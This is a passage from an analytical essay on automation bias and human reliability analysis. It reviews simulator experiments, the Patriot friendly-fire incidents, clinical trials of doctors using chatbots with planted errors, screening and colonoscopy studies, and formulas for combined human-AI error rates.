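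| Failure of the aid | Students without the aid | Students with the aid | Professional pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning of an event (omission) | 3% missed it | 40% missed it | Half missed it |
| Wrong recommendation or warning (commission) | No recommendation to follow | 65% followed it | Nearly all followed it |

The 3 percent shows that the events were easy to see. *Automation*, a report on the student research, concludes that having the aid, rather than a general tendency to complacency, caused the omissions, because both groups faced the same events. The students with the aid did modestly better on the events it handled correctly, so an average over the whole flight would have hidden much of the harm.

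The comparison is weaker for errors of commission, because students without the aid had no bad advice to resist. The pilots had no comparison group without automation, so their results show that experience did not protect them but do not show how many errors the automation caused.

Many of the pilots later remembered seeing signs of an engine fire that were not there. They may have filled in what a real fire would have looked like. An accident investigator who relied on their accounts would conclude that they had checked the other instruments and found support for the warning.

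Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person would help catch an aid's failures. Two-person crews missed events the aid didn't report, and followed its wrong directives, as often as people working alone. If one person misses 40 percent of the unreported events, two people checking independently would both miss only 16 percent. The crews got no such benefit. Both members relied on the same aid, so a reliability analyst would expect very high dependence between their errors and little gain from a second person.

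In the same experiment, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, perhaps because a wrong recommendation gives a trained person something to question. When the aid gives no warning, nothing prompts the person to check, so they have to keep looking at the instruments throughout the flight. The wartime pilots who trusted failed artificial horizons had the same difficulty.

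### Reliability, workload and the cost of checking

In an experiment published in 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied when people stop monitoring an automated system. Volunteers flew a simulated aircraft by hand and managed its fuel while an automated system dealt with engine faults. They had to step in whenever the automation missed a fault. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others.

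People detected about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, but about four-fifths when it varied. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When the automation performed steadily, people seem to have decided that they could attend to something else, whereas changes in its performance gave them a reason to keep checking.

Workload mattered just as much. When other volunteers only had to monitor the engines, they detected nearly all the failures, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The busier volunteers could therefore have seen the failures, but looking at the engine display meant looking away from the flying and fuel tasks. This limits how far Mackworth's result explains automation bias, because his observers missed signals when they had a single dull task, while Parasuraman's volunteers missed failures mainly when they had too much to do.

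A busy person might neglect to check a reliable aid because checks so rarely find a failure. Suppose each check takes ten seconds. If the aid is wrong once in 100 cases, a person who checks every case spends about 17 minutes for each failure found. If it is wrong once in 10,000, that rises to nearly 28 hours. Checking may still be worthwhile if a failure could kill someone, but the person doing it sees almost no sign that it is useful. Endsley, summarising some 30 years of research, similarly writes that as automation becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and take over when necessary.

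So skipping some checks can be a reasonable use of limited time. More checking would have made the volunteers' flying or fuel management worse. Skipping checks is an error only when someone checks less than the likely harm justifies, and an experiment that counts only missed failures cannot show how much checking is enough.

Thorough checking can also cancel the benefit of the aid. Bainbridge cites an experiment by A. R. Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer support. The operators still made every decision themselves, so checking the computer only added to their work.

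### When false alarms teach people to ignore an aid

Parasuraman and Victor Riley used "misuse" to mean relying too much on automation and "disuse" to mean neglecting automation that would have helped. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and even an accurate alarm can produce many of them when the danger is rare.

Suppose a dangerous condition is present in 1 of every 1,000 cases. An alarm detects 99 percent of the dangerous cases and sounds falsely in 1 percent of the safe ones. In 100,000 cases, the alarm will sound correctly 99 times and falsely 999 times, so only about one alarm in 11 is real. An operator who learns from experience that most alarms are false is right. But if the operator then responds to only one alarm in 11, more or less at random, about ten of every 11 detected emergencies will go unanswered.

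A designer can reduce false alarms by setting the alarm to sound only on stronger evidence, but the alarm will then miss more real dangers. Because people will have come to trust it, they may be less likely to notice those dangers themselves. This adjustment reduces disuse but can increase automation bias.

Organisations sometimes respond to nuisance alarms by switching them off. In 1997 a Korean Air jet struck a hill on its approach to Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The airport's radar system could warn controllers when an aircraft was too low, but the Federal Aviation Administration had disabled the warning over most of the area to stop nuisance alerts. The NTSB listed that decision as a contributing cause.

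### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them as aircraft or missiles, and can fire automatically or on its crew's command.

On 23 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery detected it. The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the crew had reason to think they were its target. The Tornado's descent fit the computer's criteria for such missiles, which the British board of inquiry later found were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world.

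The crew's one quick check was to send an electronic identification query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no reply. The board thought that the Tornado's equipment had probably failed, and it also found that the battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of query. The lack of a reply was weaker evidence of an enemy missile than it seemed, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would not reply either.

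The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider picture of air traffic. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado, Kevin Main and David Williams.

The board found that the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited. Waiting was therefore the best check available, but it could have killed the crew if the missile had been real.

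On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats the Patriot case as an error of commission. But the crew that fired on the Tornado had no reliable instrument contradicting the computer, as the students in the simulator did. The crew's trust in the computer mattered because they had so little else to go on, and much of that trust came from the Army's training.

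The traffic over Iraq also made a missile warning less likely to be correct than in the heavy missile attacks the Army had prepared for. The US Defense Science Board later put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at roughly 4,000 to one. At that ratio, a computer that detected every missile but mistook one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile would be wrong in about half of its missile warnings.

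Kahn and her colleagues contrast the Army's approach with the US Navy's use of AEGIS, a shipborne air-defence system, where policy gave more weight to human judgement. That policy also carries a risk. In 1988 the crew of the AEGIS cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them.

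## Measured errors when people decide with AI advice

The students in the flight simulator could have caught every failure of their aid by looking at the instruments. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a patient has no equally reliable source to check, and the chatbot may be better at diagnosis than the doctor. To find out whether this kind of aid helps, researchers need to know how people perform when the advice is right, when it is wrong and when there is none, but few studies measure all three.

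### When the AI is better than the person

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Combining the two helped when people outperformed the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, described in Medical Economics, came to a similar conclusion about doctors.

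Such averages cover very different human-AI teams. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 papers into five kinds of team and questioned whether findings from one kind apply to another. In one experiment, a person and an AI checked faces at the door of a restricted building, while in another, two people and an AI took reconnaissance photographs from the air.

Three randomised trials can be compared more closely, because in each one doctors received up to six written cases and were scored on their diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran the first in the United States. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the second, run in Pakistan with doctors who had all first taken a course on using chatbots.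 Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, ran the third, also in the United States. The first row gives medians and the others give means.

| Trial | Doctors | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Chatbot alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Pakistan, 2024–25 | 58 | 43% | 71% | 83% |
| US, 2026 | 70 | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 87% |

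The doctors in the first trial gained almost nothing from a chatbot that was much better at the task than they were. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that they also saved little time, taking 519 seconds per case instead of 565. They must have overlooked or overridden much sound advice, or failed to ask for it. Psychologists call the tendency to override a more accurate algorithm "algorithm aversion", and it is strongest among highly trained experts, according to Medical Economics.

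Everett and colleagues suspected that the doctors in the first trial had not known how to question a chatbot. They had GPT-4 and the doctor each analyse the case, then had GPT-4 list where the two agreed and disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. The cases and scoring were the same as in the first trial, and the doctors' unaided scores were almost identical across the two, so the larger gain probably came from the new procedure. The Pakistani doctors gained most, but they also had the most room to improve. Since all of them had taken the course, their trial can't show how much the course contributed.

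The last column of the table makes the chatbot look better than it would in a clinic, because in a written case somebody has already examined the patient and selected the facts that matter. A doctor in a clinic has to obtain those facts, and an error at that stage would distort the chatbot's answer too.

### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. Each doctor was given six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

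Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those given partly flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5 percent and 76.1 percent of cases, respectively. The 76.1 percent figure understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the advice that group received was sound. If both groups did equally well when the advice was sound, the second group was right in only about 62 percent of cases with flawed advice, which would raise the human error probability (HEP) for the first-choice diagnosis from about 0.10 to 0.38. Only about 70 percent of the doctors consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read its advice was probably larger.

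The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors do worse with a chatbot that is wrong half the time than with none. Unaided doctors in the earlier Pakistani trial scored 42.6 percent, compared with 73.3 percent for the doctors given flawed advice in this one. Even this chatbot may therefore have done more good than harm, but the two trials involved different doctors and the cases may not have been equally hard.

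A year later, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) reported a follow-up in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six. Half the doctors also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which came from three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Evidently, training alone had not enabled the doctors to find every error they could correct.

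Radiologists have shown higher error rates. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12of the next 40 were wrong. The human error probability (HEP) rose from 0.20 with a correct suggestion to 0.80 with a wrong one among inexperienced radiologists, and from 0.18 to 0.55 among the most experienced.

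Some of those ratings would have been wrong without any AI, and the experiment doesn't show how many. Other studies measured unaided performance and found that bad advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals, whose accuracy fell below their baseline when the AI was wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* summarises an earlier experiment in which a systematically biased AI also lowered clinicians' accuracy below their baseline, to 61.7 percent. When they were shown an explanation of the AI's prediction, their accuracy was 63.9 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

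### Explanations that persuade

Explanations should help people spot an AI's errors, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 623 people without medical training. Each person judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole, both with and without an AI that was right about ten of the 12. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model.

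| What people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations helped more than any other format when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Their net effect was positive because the AI was usually right. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, written explanations would still lead to better decisions than predictions alone, as long as the AI was right more than about 58 percent of the time.

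That calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but missing a melanoma is worse than mistaking a harmless mole for one. With AI of any kind, people's average accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 percent, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy on harmless moles rose by about 11 points. Half the photographs showed melanomas, so accuracy on those can have risen by only about one point. People would have reached 83 percent overall by copying every answer the AI gave.

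Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. The doctors' first choice was right 11.5 percent of the time without AI and about 33 percent with it, although the AI was right in roughly 79 percent of the cases. When the doctors could list three diagnoses, the AI raised their accuracy from 16 to about 60 percent. Many of them seem to have added the AI's answer to the list without putting it first.

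Wrong AI predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* calls their expertise a firewall. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because copying a wrong answer lowers accuracy only when the doctor would otherwise have diagnosed the rash correctly. Unaided, the doctors probably got about 11% or fewer of the photographs with wrong predictions right, so their accuracy on those photographs could have fallen by at most about 11 points, even if they had followed every wrong prediction.

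The same problem affects the study's measure of deference. Xu and colleagues called people "deferential" if they misjudged every photograph that the AI misjudged. For most doctors, there were only two or three such photographs. A doctor with an 11.5 percent chance of getting each one right would miss both of two photographs 78 percent of the time, even without seeing the AI's advice. So the finding that deferential people did worst without AI is partly built into the definition. Medical students deferred more than doctors on the same task, which supports the idea that experience helps. But students who knew less would also have met the definition more often.

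In the mammogram experiment, radiologists did well when the AI's suggestions were right. Wrong suggestions harmed the performance of experienced radiologists too, but less than that of inexperienced ones. The least experienced may also gain most from good advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers of chest images improved most with AI. Giving the aid only to experts would therefore protect a hospital's junior doctors from bad advice but lose much of the benefit.

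### Whether the person judges first

A person who has already made a judgement can weigh a wrong suggestion against it. Xu and colleagues report that both the public and the doctors did worse on the photographs the AI got wrong when they saw its answer before making their own judgement. Across all the photographs, however, the order made no reliable difference to final accuracy.

Showing the AI's answer first raised the share of members of the public who were deferential by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which could be chance. The largest increase among doctors was 19 points, with written explanations. But the study split 153 doctors across eight conditions, about 19 in each, so that increase amounts to three or four people.

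Everett and colleagues found a small advantage in the opposite direction. Doctors who saw the chatbot's analysis first scored 85 percent and those who answered first scored 82 percent, a gap that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a gap less likely to be chance. The chatbot did better than the doctors, so those who answered first may have been slow to give up a worse answer. When they did revise their decisions, the score rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

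Judging before seeing the AI's advice therefore has a small downside when the AI is right, and its benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much an error matters. Neither study included enough wrong advice to measure that benefit well.

Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor influenced the chatbot. They had instructed it to analyse each case independently, but in a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the chatbot's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the chatbot went first. A human reliability analyst would call this dependence. A doctor who takes the chatbot's agreement as a second opinion may only be seeing their own diagnoses repeated, and the only sure way to prevent that is to withhold the doctor's answer until the chatbot has finished.

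### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the completed MASAI trial. An AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it, and marked suspicious areas on the image. The trial compared 53,043 women screened with AI and 52,872 screened without it (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

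In mammography screening, AI support raised the number of cancers found by 29 percent and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent without increasing false alarms, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI*. These results did not measure how many cancers the radiologists had missed. To measure this, the researchers waited two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026).

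Those rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers. A difference of 11 could easily be due to chance, and Gommers told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was not large enough to show that AI was better on this measure. The trial was designed to show, and did show, that AI support was not meaningfully worse.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 73.8 percent without AI, and epocrates reports a statistically significant improvement with it. The other published figures imply that sensitivity with AI was about 80 percent, and that the AI group had nearly 80 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, but some may have been growing too slowly to ever do harm.

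The AI's role and error rate help explain why it worked well in Sweden, while radiologists in Dratsch's experiment made serious errors with it. Dratsch's team gave radiologists an AI rating to accept or reject, and made it wrong in 30 percent of the later cases. In Sweden, the AI's scores mainly determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Two read those with high scores, and one still read those with low scores. Low scores were also nearly always right, because fewer than one woman in 100 had a cancer for screening to find.

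The two studies also measured different things. The Swedish researchers compared one whole screening programme with another and did not separate the cases in which the AI was wrong. Some radiologists may well have missed cancers because the AI gave them a low score. If so, the extra cancers found with the AI's help outnumbered those missed.

### Why experiments contain so many AI errors

Researchers plant errors in AI advice because they would otherwise see hardly any. The 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had 264 cases between them. If the chatbot had been wrong in one case in 100, the researchers would have expected two or three errors in the whole trial, far too few to measure how doctors respond.

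This makes the overall harm look larger than it would be in practice. In the Pakistani trial, doctors got about 10 percent of their first-choice diagnoses wrong with sound advice and, on the assumption above, 38 percent wrong with flawed advice. The average error rate is therefore 24 percent when half the advice is flawed, but it would be 11 percent if only one recommendation in 20 were flawed.

The 38 percent might change if the AI erred less often. A doctor who catches one absurd recommendation will look harder at the next, and an aid that is wrong half the time gives the doctor many chances to catch one. Like the volunteers who monitored steadily reliable automation in the 1990s, people who use an AI that rarely errs may miss a larger share of its errors than these experiments suggest. But if one recommendation in 20 were flawed and the doctors went wrong on 80 percent of those, their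 average error rate would still be only 13 percent.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than real ones. Researchers choose clinically important errors and decide which cases will contain them. A real AI may make most of its errors on unusual patients, whom doctors also find difficult, or repeat the same error. Tests with planted errors are therefore a fair way to find out whether people can be misled, but they give a poor estimate of how often this will happen.

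The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the American professional body for the field, calls for both kinds of test. In its *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership*, it asks developers of safety-critical AI to show that people are at least as safe with the AI as without it, both when the AI is reliable and when it is not.

Data from ordinary clinics are still scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared some patients' cases before they saw a specialist. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish those specialists' notes from the notes of specialists without the chatbot. It did little better than chance, so the doctors had evidently not copied the chatbot's text wholesale. But comparing the notes this way would not detect a doctor who accepted a wrong suggestion and wrote it up in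 their own words.

### Whether people lose skill

An aid can also affect decisions people make without it. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators would lose skills they no longer practised, and colonoscopy now provides a direct test. Doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and an AI marks possible growths on the video.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their Polish clinics began to use it. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. HMP Global Learning Network gives a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

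The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so a change in the patients or in the clinics' workload could account for some of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

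Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
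|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. The less experienced doctors had found more polyps while the AI was on but did not keep the improvement.

The Norwegian results do not refute the Polish ones. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure to AI were 0.69 times the odds before it. For the experienced Norwegians the figure was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a moderate loss is still possible. Two studies of the same true effect would differ by at least that much about 7 percent of the time. The AI also did not help the experienced Norwegians while it was on, so they may never have depended on it.

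Among the less experienced doctors, learning from practice could hide a loss of skill. They reached the last period nearly two years after starting and would normally have improved by then. Three of the seven also performed no more than 25 colonoscopies in that last period.

Learning with an AI from the start may have yet another effect. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. They studied only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

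People can also learn an AI's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes an experiment in which volunteers classified images of tissue by the proportion of dark and light cells. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 images and wrong advice on the other ten, which all had one particular mixture, although the volunteers could see the correct answer for themselves. Those who had received the advice kept making the same error after it stopped. A simple before-and-after score might record this as a loss of skill, which more practice would help restore, but people who have learned a false rule need to find out that it is false.

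### The school strike in Minab

In February 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in the city of Minab killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) recounts press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The US military was using Palantir's Maven targeting system. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

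The three reported causes involve different errors. If the intelligence was out of date, the system may have worked correctly on false information, and a reviewer who trusted it would have been in the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island. If someone raised a warning and others ignored it, part of the failure was how people treated each other's information. Over-reliance on AI would mean that reviewers accepted a recommendation they had the means and time to question.

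Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Review may have been hurried, but the pace alone does not establish that, because many people may have worked in parallel on targets chosen well in advance. To judge whether automation bias contributed, investigators would need to know what the system displayed about the school, what other information the reviewers could see and how long they had to look at it.

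## Calculating the reliability of a person and an AI aid together

### Altitude errors in computerised cockpits

NASA once had nuclear risk analysts from the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory study pilots who share their job with a computer. The pilots flew "glass-cockpit" airliners, in which a flight management system can fly nearly every phase of a flight. In *Lessons Learned from Pilot Errors Using Automated Systems in Advanced Technology Aircraft*, Nelson, Byers and colleagues used methods from human reliability analysis (HRA) to study altitude deviations, which happen when a crew fails to reach or hold the altitude that air traffic control has assigned.

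The analysts built two models of the task. The first followed the order of events, using an event tree that combined the crew's actions with the autopilot's and branched into 26 possible scenarios. The analysts then drew THERP trees for the human actions. In the tree for setting up the autopilot, a pilot might forget to enter the new altitude, and the second pilot might fail to give a reminder. Further down, a pilot might enter the wrong altitude or accidentally cancel the mode that levels the aircraft off. The second model started from the purpose of the flight and divided it into six functions, such as navigation planning and landing. It helped the analysts see whether a crew had been busy with something else.

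Nelson and colleagues then searched NASA's incident-reporting system, to which pilots and controllers send accounts of their own errors. They reviewed 200 reports from April 1991 to January 1992, kept those in which automation played a part, and mapped 31 of them onto the models. For 15 more reports, they used the models to write questions for follow-up calls.

The errors clustered where crews set up the autopilot for a change of altitude. Some crews did not understand what the system would do, and others operated or monitored it wrongly. A third group understood it but did not expect an error in design or maintenance. The analysts concluded that pilots had delegated both flying and monitoring for deviations to the automation. They also noted that automation reduced workload mostly when workload was already low, as in cruise, and could increase it when a controller changed the clearance during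 a busy descent.

The study gives no error probabilities because nobody had counted the altitude changes that went well. The wartime survey of pilots' errors lacked a similar count. The analysts had also discarded reports in which automation played no part, so the sample cannot be used to estimate what share of altitude deviations automation caused. The study did show that an event tree can include a machine's actions and a person's in one sequence, while THERP's trees break down the person's part.

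### The joint error formula

Suppose an AI answers every case and a person either accepts the answer or overrides it. The final answer can be wrong in two ways. The AI may be wrong and the person may let the error through, or the AI may be right and the person may replace its answer with a wrong one. The rate of final errors is therefore:

final error rate = p × m + (1 − p) × v

Here p is the AI's error rate, m is the chance that a wrong answer is still wrong after review, and v is the chance that the reviewer makes a correct answer wrong.

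In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases, an AI that is wrong 2 percent of the time gives 200 wrong answers and 9,800 correct ones. A reviewer who judged independently would miss 5 percent of the AI's errors. THERP's dependence formulas raise this miss rate to about 19 percent for moderate dependence and 52.5 percent for high dependence. If the reviewer also overrides 1 percent of the correct answers, that adds 98 errors.

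| Dependence | AI errors that pass | Total, with 98 wrong overrides | Wrong overrides by a reviewer who defers | Total for a reviewer who defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 108 | 98 | 108 |
| Moderate | 37 | 135 | 84 | 121 |
| High | 105 | 203 | 49 | 154 |
| Complete | 200 | 298 | 0 | 200 |

With high dependence and 98 wrong overrides, 203 errors remain after review, compared with 200 without it. The organisation would also have paid for the reviewer's time.

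But a reviewer who defers to the AI also overrides it less often. High dependence in THERP amounts to following the AI in half the cases, so the reviewer can override it only in the other half. The wrong overrides then fall from 98 to 49, and the total falls to 154. The problem with a fixed override rate is obvious in the bottom row, because a reviewer who accepts everything cannot also override 98 answers.

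If a is the share of cases in which the reviewer simply follows the AI, the sum becomes:

final errors = a × (errors of the AI alone) + (1 − a) × (errors after independent review)

In the example the AI alone makes 200 errors and independent review leaves 108, so any deference to the AI makes the result worse. If the reviewer's judgement were poorer and wrongly changed 3 percent of the AI's correct answers, independent review would leave 304 errors, and deferring half the time would cut that to 252. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical therefore helps only if their independent review leaves fewer errors than the AI makes alone.

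The fixed override rate still applies to a reviewer who doesn't defer to the AI but misses its errors because both have the same blind spot. That reviewer would override correct answers as often as before, so 203 is the right total. An analyst who knows only that a reviewer misses half the AI's errors cannot tell which total applies, and must also measure how often the reviewer overrides correct answers.

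The formula gives every error the same weight, which may not suit the task. If a missed AI error did ten times as much harm as a wrong override, even the review that leaves 203 errors would reduce the weighted harm from 2,000 for the AI alone to 1,148 (105 × 10 + 98).

The three inputs also affect one another. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns that people who review the output of an aid that is right 95 percent of the time may learn that checking is usually unnecessary. He argues that the question for a regulator is "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?", which concerns only m. Suppose a better version of the AI makes 50 errors instead of 200, and the reviewer stops checking altogether. All 50 errors pass, compared with 37 under moderate dependence, but the total number of errors falls from 121 to 50 because the AI makes fewer errors and the reviewer no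 longer makes wrong overrides. Stein's concern matters more where a single uncaught error could be catastrophic, or where the AI later gets worse and nobody is checking.

### Whether an AI has one error rate

The value of p depends on the cases the AI receives. Suppose it is wrong in 1 percent of ordinary cases and 21 percent of unusual ones. If 5 percent of cases are unusual, its overall error rate is 2 percent. If the unusual share rises to 15 percent, the rate doubles to 4 percent, although nobody has changed the model.

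Developers change their models. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that any analysis of an AI that keeps learning will quickly go out of date. They add that current models are so large that their behaviour is hard to predict, so they may make kinds of error that no analyst has listed.

An AI model's error rate can be hard to estimate even when the model doesn't change. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web access and 46 without it. Each agent made only one run under each condition, and the same model can give different answers on different runs. For one failure in 50 attempts, the usual 95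 percent confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 9, and it applies only to problems like these.

Web access did not always help. With it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got one problem wrong because it used starting data from a published paper instead of the data the problem specified. It did not make that error without web access. An HRA analyst would treat web access as a performance shaping factor (PSF) whose effect varies by task.

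An analyst could partly address the problem of stability by tying an AI's error rate to a version of the model, a task and a type of case, much as HRA has always given a person different error probabilities for different tasks. An AI's error rate is easier to measure than a person's, because an AI can work through thousands of test cases without getting tired. A standard sample-size calculation suggests that testing an updated model on about 480 cases with known answers would usually reveal a rise in its error rate from 2 to 4 percent. The test cases have to resemble real ones, though, and running the same 50 problems a hundred times would provide little evidence of how the AI would handle an unusual case.

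The required error rate depends on what the AI does. In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a researcher at the Halden project in Norway contrasts an AI that is right 94 percent of the time with nuclear process control, which needs failure rates of around one in a million. He thinks engineers can test a machine-learning controller well enough if they confine it to known inputs and outputs and install a separate safety system behind it. A language model is harder to confine. However, the one-in-a-million standard applies to whole systems with several layers of protection, and human operators do not meet it either. For example, THERP's nominal probability for misreading a chart recorder is 0.006. An AI that only advises an operator could reasonably be held to a standard closer to a human colleague's, provided the operator and the safety systems actually protect against its errors.

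### Whether the errors are independent

Assuming that two imperfect checkers miss hazards independently can make almost any pair look good. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes a case where a person notices 80 percent of hazards and an AI notices 60 percent. Multiplying the miss rates, 0.2 × 0.4, gives a joint failure rate of 8 percent. The argument depends on the person and the AI missing mostly different hazards.

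With THERP's high dependence, the person would miss 60 percent of the hazards that the AI missed, and the joint failure rate would be 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 percent. That is worse than the 20 percent the person would miss working alone. Correlation by itself could not produce this result, because the hazards that both checkers miss cannot outnumber the hazards that either one misses. The person must have become less careful because of the AI. An analyst who used Fitts's correlation term would also need to account for this change in the person's error rate.

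Hamza notes in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* that nuclear analysts did not treat operators' failures as independent even in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study.

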